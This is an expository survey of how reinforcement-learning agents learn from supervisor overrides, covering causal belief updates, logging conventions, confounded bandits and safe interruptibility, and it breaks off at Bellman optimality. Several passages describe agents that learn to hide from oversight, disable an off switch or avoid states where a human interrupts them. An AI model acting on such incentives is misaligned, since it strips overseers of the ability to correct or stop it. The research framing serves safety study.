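# How Reinforcement-Learning Agents Represent Interventions by Other Agents and Humans

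## What an override is and what it means for an agent to represent one

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The textbook version assumes that the action the agent picks is the one that happens. In practice, this often fails because of overrides, in which a human, another agent or a safety system replaces the action the agent would have taken. For example, a safety driver grabs the wheel, a remote pilot takes over a drone, or an onboard collision-avoidance system substitutes its own turn. The supervisor is whoever or whatever carries out the override. The proposed action is the one the agent selected, and the executed action is the one that took effect.

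After an override, the agent's experience includes an event that the agent did not choose. Training may treat this event as the agent's own action, as part of the environment, or as someone else's choice, and the resulting agents can behave quite differently. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but will not be there afterwards. A car that has learned to rely on the supervisor is then dangerous. They also consider agents that learn to hide from oversight, or to disable an off switch in advance, because overrides reduce their reward.

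### A robot at a crossing

Suppose a robot has to cross a road and can choose "go" or "stop". Going gives a reward of 10 if the crossing is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. Stopping gives 0. The crossing is dangerous with probability 0.2, and the robot cannot sense whether it is. Always going would therefore give an average reward of −2. A supervisor may change "go" to "stop".

Researchers usually describe problems of this sort as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The return is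 the discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and the goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

Many algorithms learn a policy by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Each logged experience updates the estimate for the action it records. If the agent chooses "go", an override makes it "stop", and the log records "go", then the outcome of stopping can change the value of "go".

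The crossing robot does not see the danger, which is part of the state, so its problem is a partially observable MDP, in which observations give the agent only partial information about the state. An ideal agent would keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part of the world, and update it with every observation. Trained agents mostly approximate this with a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next. The network computes each new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, using a learned function. The hidden state could therefore keep a trace of an engine the robot heard two seconds ago.

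Agents sometimes need such memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through traffic using patchy sensor data. A policy without memory levelled off at about 10% success with three other aircraft, while a recurrent policy progressed to traffic of ten.

An override occurs when a supervisor's command replaces the action that an agent's policy proposes. At each step t, the policy proposes an action aₜ, and a variable mₜ records the source of the executed action. If mₜ = 0, the executed action is aₜ. If mₜ = k, it is the command of supervisor k. While a supervisor flies a drone, for example, the drone's policy keeps proposing turns that are not executed, and its memory keeps taking in observations that result from the supervisor's flying. This continues until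 handback, when the agent regains control. Roughly, an agent represents an override if something inside it encodes the value of mₜ.

### Seeing a stop and setting a stop

Whether the robot can learn anything about the road from an executed "stop" depends on why the stop happened, and reasoning about why requires a causal model. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a structural causal model as a list of the variables of interest, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some outside noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph.

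Suppose the robot always proposes "go" and the supervisor can see the danger, D. The executed action A then depends on D, and the reward R depends on both. The joint probability splits into three factors:

P(D, A, R) = P(D) · P(A | D) · P(R | D, A)

Conditioning on A = stop means looking only at the occasions on which a stop occurred. The factor P(A | D) still applies, and since the supervisor mostly steps in when there is danger, danger is more common on those occasions than overall. A causal intervention, written do(A = stop), sets A from outside its usual causes. This removes the factor P(A | D), leaving P(D) · P(R | D, stop), and the probability of danger stays at 0.2. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. The running time is evidence about the season unless someone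 set it by hand.

The chance of an outcome can differ greatly between an action an agent chose and the same action ordered by someone else. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives a sports example. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot goes in exactly when the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each is independently healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who can't observe the player's health but sees a shot from close range can infer that the player is healthy, so the chance of a goal is 1/2. If the coach instead orders a shot from close range, the player may not be healthy, and the chance drops to 1/4. The player's health is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both an action and its outcome.

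Schulte and Poupart use the example to argue that an agent learning from its own experience need not worry about confounders. Such an agent has access to everything that caused its actions, and once it conditions on all the direct causes of an action, conditioning on the action gives the same answer as intervening on it. The agent can therefore estimate the effects of its actions from the plain statistics of its log.

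An override by a better-informed supervisor violates the premise, because the executed "stop" was caused by something the supervisor saw and the robot did not. The robot is then in the coach's position with respect to its own body. The argument still holds for the action the robot proposed, since all the causes of that action are on the robot's side. It also holds if the supervisor decides from exactly the observations the robot has.

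Engineers use the word "intervention" for what a safety driver does, while causal theorists use it for do(A), and the two only sometimes coincide. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, complains that existing causal frameworks give no indication of which behaviours or physical changes should count as interventions. A supervisor who stops the robot on the toss of a coin performs something very close to do(A = stop), but one who stops it on seeing a lorry does not, at least from the robot's perspective, because the lorry also determines the reward the robot would have received for "go".

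### What the log contains

The same override can be recorded in different ways in the data an agent learns from. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed systems in which a safety mechanism corrects the agent's actions and found four conventions. The learner may store the proposed action with the reward that followed ("naive"), the proposed action with that reward minus a penalty, the executed action ("safe action"), or two records, one for the penalised proposal and one for the executed action. Conrad and colleagues add another option, a flag that marks the step as overridden. A supervisor may also change the agent's situation instead of its action, by carrying a robot back to its depot or switching it off.

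For a single event, in which the robot proposed "go", the supervisor substituted "stop" and the robot is still waiting at the kerb, the records look like this (p is the penalty):

| Form of logging | Record | What else would leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action only | stop, still waiting, 0 | The robot chose to stop |
| Proposed action only | go, still waiting, 0 | The motor stalled |
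| Proposed action with penalty | go, still waiting, −p | A stall that costs something |
| Two separate records | go, still waiting, −p; and stop, still waiting, 0 | One costly stall and one chosen stop |
| Both actions and a source flag | go, stop, overridden, still waiting, 0 | Nothing, if the flag is reliable |
| Changed state or ended episode | go, back at depot (or end), 0 | A road that leads back, or an ordinary ending |

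An override looks identical to the agent's own choice only when the log records just the executed action. A learning algorithm could in principle compare the logged "stop" with the probability that the policy gave to stopping, and a very low probability would suggest an override. But if the policy sometimes stops on its own, the algorithm cannot tell from the log whether a given stop was an override.

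Logging only the proposed action avoids that mix-up, but the override becomes part of how the world responds to "go". The robot can learn that "go" sometimes fails at this crossing, and even where it fails. It can't tell from the data whether a supervisor or a bad motor is responsible. A penalty lowers the robot's reward when "go" fails, and ending the episode removes any later reward, but neither shows what caused the failure.

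The choice of convention depends more on the mathematics of training than on any view about agency. Krasowski and colleagues reason that storing the proposed action suits on-policy algorithms, which learn from experience gathered by the current policy, because the executed action did not come from that policy. Off-policy algorithms also learn from other behaviour, so the executed action suits them better. The survey's overview of general-purpose methods assigns one of the four conventions to 13 methods that replace an unsafe action or shift it to the nearest safe one. Eleven of the 13 store the proposed action, six of them with a penalty, so most of this literature records the override as a fact about the environment. The other two store the executed action.

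What the learning algorithm stores can differ from what the policy receives as input while it acts. In the drone study, the ordinary recurrent policy observes the last two executed actions but not who chose them. The modified versions also receive the agent's previous proposal and a yes-or-no flag for whether a supervisor replaced it. Comparing the proposed and executed actions would provide the same information as the flag, except when the supervisor commands the action the agent had proposed. Even with the flag, the policy has no input that identifies the supervisor or the reason for the override. Conrad and colleagues defend this as realistic because a vehicle can report that it replaced a command more easily than it can report why.

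### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The agent represents overrides" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that, under a given learning rule, the policy that comes out of training depends on how the supervisor behaves. One can test this by changing when or how often the supervisor steps in, training again, and checking whether the policy changes. Sometimes one can prove the answer from the update equation. Langlois and Everitt extend the MDP so that the executed action may differ from the one the agent selected. They note that an algorithm that never observes the override rule and trains only on samples still maps each override rule to some policy. For example, a robot with no memory could learn to avoid a crossing where "go" never works and use another one.

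A stronger claim is that the network's internal state encodes that an override happened, and perhaps who caused it. This does not follow from the learning-rule claim. The robot that avoids the crossing has a policy shaped by hundreds of overrides but no trace of any single one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models the override problem in this way. The agent's decision rule depends on how overrides work, but the agent makes each decision without information about whether the action went through.

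In the drone study, the training code uses the source variable mₜ to cancel the part of the update that would credit or penalize the policy for a proposed action that was not executed. The ordinary recurrent policy was trained under the same conditions. The training procedure therefore distinguished overridden steps from others, but the network had no input that identified them.

The usual evidence that a network encodes a variable comes from a probe, a simple predictor trained to read the variable from the hidden state and then tested on new episodes. Probe results are easy to over-interpret. A robot stands still after an override, so a probe that detects only standing still will appear to detect that somebody stopped the robot. A fair test compares a robot that the supervisor stopped with one that stopped by itself, at the same spot with the same sensor readings. Showing that the network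 encodes *who* acted would require two supervisors issuing the same command.

Conrad and colleagues ran matched pairs of flights, with and without an override, and fitted probes to the hidden states. Their probes read out variables such as position, distance to other aircraft and the next action, but not the source of the last action. They therefore measure how an override affects the rest of the memory, not whether the memory contains a record of the override. A negative result is also hard to interpret because, as Conrad and colleagues acknowledge, the information may survive in a form that a linear probe misses.

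The strongest claim is that the agent's behaviour depends on the encoding. Testing this requires changing the encoding while holding the environment fixed. Reading the flag from the hidden state with a probe is not enough, because if the flag is an input, a probe will probably find it whether or not the part of the network that selects actions uses it. It is also not enough that the robot acts differently after an override, because the override has usually left it in a different place.

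The drone study comes closest to this with a memory transplant. At handback, Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an interrupted flight into the matched uninterrupted flight, leaving position and current observation unchanged. Collisions became more frequent, which is good evidence that behaviour depends on something the override left in memory. But because the transplant moved the entire memory, it does not show that the relevant part is a record of who was in control. Testing that would require altering only the component that a probe reads as "overridden" and observing what the agent does.

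### Fixed rules and other agents as supervisors

Many supervisors are simple programs. In the systems that Krasowski and colleagues survey, a safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if it can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. If it returns 0, a replacement function supplies a verified action, either at random or from a failsafe controller. The safety function may reject harmless actions, but it never passes an unsafe one. Such a supervisor applies the same rule to a given state and proposed action every time. If the robot observes the same state as the supervisor, it loses little by treating the supervisor as part of the environment, because "go fails here" is then a stable regularity.

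The supervisor can also be another learning agent, as in *DESTA* (2021), a method for safe reinforcement learning. Its Safety Agent observes the action that the Task Agent would take, and learns both at which states to assume control and what to do there, without preprogrammed safety responses. It therefore learns its rule for overriding in response to the Task Agent's policy.

Kenton and colleagues offer a criterion for telling the two apart. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. If vehicles started to mount the kerb where the robot waits at the crossing, stopping would no longer protect it. A fixed rule would still stop the robot there, but a human supervisor who learned of the change would not, and neither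 would a supervisor still in training. A trained network with frozen weights fails the test, as the thermostat does, although the process that trained it counts as an agent. A supervisor can therefore be an agent during training and a complicated fixed rule once deployed.

A supervisor may have private information, have different aims or adapt, but these properties do not always occur together. The scripted supervisors in the drone study include a planner with access to the true positions of all aircraft, a cautious one that maximises separation and ignores the destination, and a hostile one that steers away from the goal and towards the nearest aircraft. They differ in information and aims, and none learns. Only the trial with a human operator, which included forty interrupted flights for each type of network, involved a supervisor who might have adapted.

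A supervisor's private information makes an override worth learning from, since a stop can then indicate a danger that the robot's sensors missed. A stop is weaker evidence of danger when the supervisor has different aims, because they will also stop the robot at safe crossings. Adaptation affects how long what the robot learns stays accurate. If the robot becomes more careful and the supervisor relaxes in response, last month's log no longer describes this month's overrides, even though the road has not changed. A robot that learned to treat those overrides as a property of the crossing is now wrong about the crossing and would have to relearn it from scratch.

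## When an action counts as evidence about the world

A robot that learns from a "stop" can make two opposite errors. It can treat its own stop as evidence that the road is dangerous, even though it knew nothing about the road when it stopped, or it can ignore a stop by a supervisor who had seen a lorry. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse the first error, which they call self-delusion, in *Shaking the foundations*. Both errors involve the same factor in the formula for updating beliefs, the probability of the action given the hidden facts. The agent should include this factor when somebody else chose the action and omit it when the agent chose the action itself.

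### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows Θ always opens that box. A program is trained on many rounds and learns how the expert's choice A relates to the content O of the opened box, but it is never given Θ.

The program forecasts perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with certainty.

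Now let the program play by itself. It picks a box from its own forecast, which amounts to tossing a fair coin, and suppose box 1 comes up. If the program processes "box 1" in the way it processed the expert's choices, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize. It would have been just as certain about box 2. Treating the choice as a causal intervention gives the right answer:

P(prize | A = 1) = 1

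P(prize | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) · 1 + P(Θ = 2) · 0 = 1/2

After an action a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating beliefs about a hidden fact θ are:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all values of θ. The factor that drops out is P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. The expert's choice is evidence about θ, but the program's isn't, because its coin doesn't depend on where the prize is. The program can still learn from o by looking into the box. But a program that conditions on its own choice has trouble learning even from o. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, every term in the conditioning formula is zero, because the expert never opens a box with a frog in it.

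Dropping the factor is correct only if the prize was in place before the choice. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box determined where the prize went, opening box 1 would put the prize there, and the program's certainty would be justified. The data on the expert's choices look the same in both cases, so evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal order as well as the probabilities.

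### Five levers

Self-delusion changes what an agent does over repeated rounds. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program imitates the expert for twenty rounds. It has a correct model of the machine and the expert but does not know which arm is best.

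The program conditioned on its own past pulls in three runs and treated them as interventions in three others. When it conditioned on them, it found the best arm in only one run. In another, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds although that arm rarely gave a reward, and in the remaining run it settled mostly on arm 2. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on in all three runs and ended mostly on the best one.

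Six short runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the parameters explain it. Under conditioning, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other given arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, the loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds, whereas without the spurious factor of 6 it would cut them to a third.

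Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this error because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, its models assign no probability to the agent's actions. An action only selects which distribution of outcomes applies, which amounts to using the intervening formula. The risk is greater for sequence models, which learn a single model that predicts the whole interaction, including the actions. The risk is smaller when the observations reveal the hidden fact, since a program that can hear the frog croak has little need for clues from anyone's choice.

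### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A network trained to predict the next item in a recording learns conditional probabilities, and nobody can apply the do() operator to it after training. Ortega and colleagues instead train the network to distinguish observations from actions by using a different teaching signal for each.

For observations, the agent learns by factual teaching. It predicts what it will see, then sees it, and is penalized more the less probability it gave to the actual observation. For actions, it learns by counterfactual teaching, so called because the agent learns from an action that nobody took. The agent predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. This action takes effect and enters the agent's memory. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and the agent is penalized according to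 the probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert's action has no further effect on the game and never enters the agent's memory.

The scheme works because the agent's actions during training depend on θ only through what it has already observed. In the five-armed game, the agent is equally likely to pull arm 3 first whichever arm is best. The expert's advice after such a pull therefore doesn't favour arm 3 unless the pull paid out, so the network learns to treat the payout, but not the agent's choice of arm, as evidence about which arm is best. With enough training and a flexible enough network, its predictions approach the expert's action probabilities given do(past actions) and the past observations.

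Recorded demonstrations can supply factual teaching but not counterfactual teaching. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 2, and the agent in training pulls arm 4. The recording does not contain the result of pulling arm 4, and the expert is no longer available to ask. A recording that begins with arm 4 cannot replace it. The expert in that recording probably pulled arm 4 because it was the best arm there, so the later payouts and choices come from a different game. Collecting more recordings does not help, since they all share this bias. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open, and they expect any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variable.

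A human takeover resembles counterfactual teaching, because the supervisor shows what to do in a situation that the robot's own actions produced. But the supervisor's action takes effect and may enter the robot's memory and log, whereas counterfactual teaching discards the expert's action. If the supervisor's action is recorded, the robot's record mixes choices it made without knowing about the danger with choices the supervisor made because of the danger.

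### What an imposed action reveals

Ortega (2015), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, argues that anything that both acts and observes must keep its actions and observations apart, because they call for different belief updates. A supervisor's override of a robot is hard to classify because the robot's wheels stop as they would after its own decision, but the cause lies outside the robot. For belief updates, the override counts as an observation. The imposed "stop" reveals nothing about the robot's policy, which proposed "go", but it may reveal what the supervisor knows. Ortega and colleagues treat language models in the same way. A word that a person forces into the text keeps its factor P(a | θ) in the belief update, while a word that the model generated loses it. Experiments would have to show whether actual models make this distinction.

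Back at the crossing, let the supervisor catch half of the dangers and raise no false alarms, and let the robot always propose "go". Of 100 crossings, 80 are safe and 20 dangerous. The supervisor overrides ten, all of them dangerous. The other 90 include the ten dangers that the supervisor missed. So the probability of danger is

- 1 after an override,
- 10/90 = 1/9 after no override,
- 0.2 for an agent that reads the stop as its own act.

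The absence of an override is informative too. It lowers the probability from the prior of 0.2 to 1/9, which raises the expected value of "go" from −2 to 3.33.

False alarms weaken the evidence. If the supervisor stops the robot at a fraction q of dangerous crossings and a fraction f of safe ones, then

P(danger | override) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8f).

With q = 1/2 and f = 1/8, this is 0.5. When f = q, it is 0.2 whatever the rate, because the supervisor's choice is then effectively random. A robot that treats the stop as its own action makes no error in that case, but its error grows as the supervisor knows more.

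The mistake affects behaviour when dangers last. Suppose that a danger persists from one moment to the next with probability 1/2, and that otherwise the state of the road is redrawn, with a 0.2 chance of danger. When the robot regains control one moment after an override, the probability of danger is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. If the supervisor still catches half of the dangers, proposing "go" has an expected reward of 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 0.5 · (−50) = −11. A robot that mistook the override for its own action still puts the probability of danger at 0.2, expects a reward of 3, and immediately proposes "go" again.

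The robot needs a way to tell the two kinds of stop apart. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol x and its self-generated version do(x) as different symbols, though they acknowledge that this is resource-intensive. Three yes-or-no variables have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each value comes in both versions. A source flag like the one Conrad and colleagues gave their drones would serve the same purpose.

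### How an informed supervisor distorts learned values

Most learning robots do no explicit Bayesian reasoning. Consider one that has no memory and simply averages the reward that followed "go". It can count either every crossing where it proposed "go" or only those where "go" took effect. If the supervisor catches a fraction q of the dangers and raises no false alarms, the average by proposed action is

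0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (1 − q) · (−50) = −2 + 10q.

Averaging by executed action divides the same total reward by fewer crossings, which gives (−2 + 10q) / (1 − 0.2q).

| Detection rate q | Danger when "go" takes effect | Average by proposed action | Average by executed action | "Go" with no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1/9 | 3 | 3.33 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

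"Stop" is always worth 0, so a robot using either kind of average prefers "go" once the supervisor catches more than a fifth of the dangers.

The average by proposed action is a true causal effect, namely what the robot gets if it proposes "go" while this supervisor is watching. The average by executed action is a biased estimate of what crossing does, because the supervisor has removed some or all of the dangerous crossings from the sample. With q = 1, the road looks perfectly safe in the robot's data.

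The bias comes from the supervisor's information, not from the overrides themselves. If the supervisor stopped half of all crossings at random, the executed average would be −2, the value of crossing without a supervisor. The proposed average would be −1, because half of the proposed crossings would stop at the kerb.

After the supervisor leaves, a robot with fixed values keeps choosing "go". If the supervisor was perfect, the robot expects 8 or 10 but gets −2 on average, when waiting would have given it 0. The better the supervisor was, the more the robot overestimates "go". A robot that keeps learning will eventually correct itself, but how soon depends on how it averages rewards. If it uses a plain average and has made 1,000 crossings under a perfect supervisor, it needs about 4,000 crossings alone, about 800 of them dangerous, before the value of "go" falls below that of "stop". If each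 new reward instead moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, a proposed-action value of 8 falls below zero after about 16 crossings on average, about three of them dangerous.

The robot cannot work out the −2 in advance from its log alone, even if the log holds both actions and a source flag. Suppose the detection rate is 0.5. Of every 100 proposals, 80 end in a reward of 10, ten in −50 and ten in an override. Without the supervisor, "go" is worth −2 if all the overridden crossings were dangerous, 4 if they were all safe, and something in between if they were mixed. The log is consistent with all of these values, so the robot needs an assumption about the supervisor to choose one. With a perfect supervisor, the log contains no accidents, so the robot cannot learn from it that an accident gives a reward of −50.

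### Whether learning online is enough

These numbers are a test of Schulte and Poupart's claim that online reinforcement learning is inherently causal. Their argument requires that the policy that gathered the data and the policy that learns from it depend on the same observations, a condition they call observation-equivalence. They hold that online learning guarantees this, even when the agent sometimes explores by acting at random.

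The claim holds for proposed actions but fails for executed ones. At a detection rate of 0.5, the average reward after proposing "go" is 3, which is also the causal effect of proposing it. The average reward after executing "go" is 3.33, but the causal effect of executing it is −2. The robot was learning online in any ordinary sense, but observation-equivalence failed because the supervisor could see better than the robot.

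In Schulte and Poupart's derivation of the belief update, the agent first drops its latest action from the evidence about the state in which it acted. They justify this by noting that the agent's policy can depend on that state only through what the agent has observed. This is the same step as deleting P(a | θ), and it protects the agent from self-delusion. But when a supervisor overrides the agent's action with "stop", the step also discards the evidence of danger, so the belief stays at 0.2.

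They also distinguish the effect of imposing an action from what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it didn't take. Suppose that the player in their sports example is close to the goal and does not shoot. A shot would have had a 0 chance of scoring, because holding back shows that the player is injured. The chance is 1/2 for a shot the coach merely sees and 1/4 for one the coach orders. For the robot, the corresponding values of "go" are 3.33 when it observes that "go" took effect, −2 when something sets "go" regardless of danger, and −50 when the supervisor has just stopped it and it asks what going would have brought. The robot can judge whether this particular override was worthwhile only from the −50, and it can't get that value by averaging over its own completed crossings.

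### Learning from what someone else would have done

One line of research in causal reinforcement learning deals with quantities like that −50. It starts from a thought experiment in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015). A casino has discovered that drunkenness and blinking lights together determine which of two slot machines a gambler is drawn to, though the gamblers don't know this. The casino programs each machine to pay badly to gamblers who are drawn to it. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. Inspectors who send gamblers to machines at random measure a win rate of 30%, the legal minimum.

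Both machines pay out 15% of the time when gamblers choose for themselves and 30% of the time when machines are assigned at random, so neither looks better, and the standard bandit algorithms that Bareinboim and colleagues tried did no better than choosing at random. But a gambler about to play machine 1 would win 15% of the time there and 45% of the time at machine 2, and the reverse holds for a gambler about to play machine 2. A gambler therefore does best by noticing which machine attracts them and playing the other one.

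The gambler should choose the action a that maximises E[Yₐ | X = x], where x is the intended action and Yₐ is the payout that a would produce. To estimate this expectation, Bareinboim and colleagues interrupt the agent just before it acts, record its intention, randomise the action, and average each action's payouts separately for each intention. The log must therefore include both the intended and the executed action.

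A gambler's own intention is evidence about the machines because the gambler was responding to blinking lights without realising it, whereas the program chose its box by tossing a coin, so its choice was no evidence about the prize. Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent has access to the causes of its own actions, which is false of this gambler. The assumption is more plausible for a robot whose proposals come from recorded sensor readings and a recorded memory state. If the learner kept the proposals but not the memory that produced them, it would lack access to some of their causes, as the gambler does.

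Later work replaced the agent's own inclination with another person's decision. In *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017) warn that watching another agent act can give different results from acting oneself. In *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) contrast an agent that replaces a human with one that takes the human's decision as a suggestion before making its own.

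*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the fullest version. At each visit, a simulated physician decides whether to give a drug based on the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. The hospital wants to automate the decision, but privacy rules hide mood and wealth from the agent. An "experimental" agent chooses the treatment from the hormone level alone. A "counterfactual" agent also sees what the physician was about to do and may choose differently.

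Even with full knowledge of the reward and transition functions, the experimental agent did about as well as random choice, with a cumulative reward of 12,162 against 12,147. The physician did far worse, with 4,649. The counterfactual agent reached 19,650 by always doing the opposite of what the physician intended. This strategy worked because the physician's decisions were systematically bad and contained information about the mood and wealth that the agent could not see.

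Zhang and Bareinboim constructed the simulation as an extreme case to make their point, but their general results do not depend on it. An optimal agent that sees the human's decision never does worse than an optimal one that doesn't. The two do equally well if the human decides only from variables that the agent can also observe. A safety rule that uses only the robot's own sensor readings therefore adds nothing to the robot's knowledge of the road. An override from a supervisor who sees further does add something, even if the supervisor has poor judgement, but this doesn't settle whether the robot should go along with it.

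Human input also takes time, so Zhang and Bareinboim limited how often the agent could consult the physician. The cumulative reward was 13,023 when advice was available for up to 10% of the running time, 15,580 for up to 50% and 18,736 for up to 90%. The benefit rose roughly in proportion to the amount of advice.

The agent in the medical simulation decides after hearing the physician's advice, but a robot learns of its supervisor's override too late to use it for anything but later decisions. That would not help in the medical simulation, where mood and wealth are randomized at every visit. For environments where the hidden state persists, Zhang and Bareinboim have the agent maintain a belief state and treat each human decision as another observation of the hidden state, as the robot did when it estimated the danger at 0.6 after handback.

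Recent work mostly addresses the same confounding in data that someone else collected. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a doctor whose intuition influences the treatment, where the goal is to estimate what aggressive treatment would achieve independently of that intuition. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) considers logs from a policy that had access to a context that will be hidden from the new policy. It corrects the reward estimates with proximal learning, which uses only observable variables but needs some of them to be usable proxies for the hidden context. For the robot, traffic noise might be such a proxy.

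*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the problem of overrides because it treats the intended and realised actions as separate variables. In its worked example, the current state and the intended action together reveal the value of a hidden confounder. Ordinary averages for each combination of state, intended action and realised action then give the counterfactual effects that Bareinboim and colleagues sought.

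Such averages require data in which the intended and realised actions differ. In the casino these data are cheap, since a randomised pull costs a coin. Learning by the same method what "go" does when the supervisor wants "stop" would require ignoring the supervisor's command at random and letting the robot drive into the road. The accidents that an imperfect supervisor fails to prevent are a poor substitute, because they show what happens when the supervisor saw no danger. A danger the supervisor misses, such as a cyclist without lights, may differ in kind from one the supervisor would notice, such as a lorry.

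## How different learning rules respond to overrides

The robot that averaged its rewards made one decision at a time. Most learning algorithms also give an early choice credit for rewards that come several steps later. How an algorithm assigns this credit determines whether it learns to avoid a supervisor, change what it proposes, or act as though nobody ever intervened.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half of the time, a human shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. The human only means to keep the robot dry, but accidentally changes its task by lowering the average reward for outdoor trips. The robot now has a reason to stay inside and sort, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

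### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an override an interruption, and they model it as a temporary change to the agent's policy. A function I(h), between 0 and 1, determines whether to interrupt after a history h of actions and observations. An interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ chooses the actions during the interruption. A number θₜ caps the probability of interruption at time t. Together they turn any base policy π into an interruptible one:

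INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

The agent's data then look as if the agent had decided to follow a different policy for a while. So the scheme deliberately makes the learner treat the override as the agent's own action, the interpretation described as a mistake in the previous section.

The base policy is safely interruptible if interruptions do no lasting damage to what it learns. More exactly, for every I and every πᴵᴺᵀ, there must be a sequence θₜ rising to 1 such that the reward the base policy would collect approaches that of an optimal policy, where both rewards are measured from the situations the interrupted agent reaches and assume no further interruptions.

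A policy that maximizes reward under interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of 0.5. One action earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. Another earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where an interruption can force a worthless move. Once θ reaches one half, the second option is worth less than 1.75, so the best policy under interruptions avoids that state. It would keep avoiding the state after the interruptions stopped, and would lose 0.2 in total reward as a result.

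The agent's cap θₜ is the probability that it obeys a button press. The proofs need this cap because a learner must keep trying every action in every state. If a supervisor blocked "go" at some crossing every time, the robot would never learn what "go" does there. One schedule that satisfies the theorems is θₜ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θₜ can rise faster.

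### Three objectives

Langlois and Everitt's modified-action MDP covers more kinds of override. It adds to an ordinary MDP the probability P_A(a | π, s) that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is π(a | s). Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting the agent act, or who inspects the agent's network. It can also describe physical causes, such as a worn motor.

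Langlois and Everitt compare three objectives that agree in an ordinary MDP but differ in a modified one, as a small example shows. The robot now sees the road perfectly. It starts at a depot and heads for either a main crossing or a side crossing. At the main crossing, "go" gives a reward of 10, "creep" gives 8 and "stop" gives 0. The side crossing gives 7. The supervisor changes half of the robot's "go" proposals at the main crossing to "stop" and never interferes with "creep". Rewards are not discounted, and the log records executed actions.

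**Reward maximisation** searches for the policy with the highest average return. That return depends on what actually happens, including any overrides, so overrides affect the choice of policy. Evolution strategies work this way. They try variants of a policy and move towards those that score well, without examining individual steps. In the robot example, the average return is 5 for proposing "go" at the main crossing, 8 for creeping across it and 7 for using the side crossing, so the robot goes to the main crossing and creeps across.

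**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. It defines the value of an action through the best action available afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

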